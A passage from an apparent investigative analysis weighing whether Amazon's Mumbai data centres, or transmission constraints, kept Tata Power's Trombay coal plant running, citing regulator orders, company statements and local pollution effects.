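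These documents show that power companies used data centres to justify keeping coal plants open. Both companies also generate electricity, so they had an interest in high forecasts. The regulator gave a different reason. Outlook Business' *MERC Grants 5-Yr Extension For Power Supply From Tata Power's Trombay Units* quotes the regulator's order to extend Tata's contract to March 2029 "in view of prevailing transmission constraints".

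The regulator had already made another customer keep buying from Trombay because of the same constraints. BEST, a public company that supplies electricity in part of Mumbai, wanted to stop because the power had recently cost as much as ₹8 to ₹11 per kilowatt-hour, but in March 2023 the regulator made it extend its contract for a year, according to MERC's *Order in Case No. 135 of 2024* (2024). India also asked utilities in 2023 not to retire coal plants until at least 2030, according to The News Minute's *Are India's net zero targets and AI ambitions on a collision course?*.

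Growing demand and limited power lines are overlapping explanations for Trombay staying open, because every new megawatt of demand in Mumbai makes the lines more of a constraint. But the orders suggest that Trombay would probably have stayed open in 2024 even without new data centres. The documents do not establish that data centres were the main cause.

Amazon's own part was smaller still, as its Mumbai data centres averaged 71 MW in 2023, less than 2% of the city's 2025 peak demand and about a seventh of the capacity of Trombay's 500 MW coal unit. Amazon spokeswoman Kylee Yonas told SourceMaterial that the company had not caused Mumbai's "emission challenges" and pointed to its renewable projects. Her denial is largely fair for 2023, but the renewable projects don't answer the complaint, because power from wind farms outside Mumbai can't replace Trombay's while the transmission lines into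 the city are full.

The delay prolongs nearby residents' exposure to the plant's pollution. Manoj Kumar, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, told SourceMaterial that Trombay contributes nearly a third of local PM2.5, particles small enough to harm health when inhaled. Mahul also has three refineries and 16 chemical factories, so nobody can trace one resident's illness to the coal plant, let alone to a data centre. Farmers near Dahanu blame ash from Adani's plant for damaged fruit, and residents worry that Adani will remove the equipment that takes sulphur dioxide out of the plant's smoke.

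Amazon will have more influence over what happens after Trombay's contract runs out in March 2029. AWS may then be filling its Thane site and building at Taloja. Both sites are outside Mumbai proper, so how much they strain the city's power supply will depend on which lines feed them. If they draw power through the same transmission bottleneck as the city and new lines are late, Tata will be able to cite a much larger load from Amazon as a reason to keep the coal plant running.
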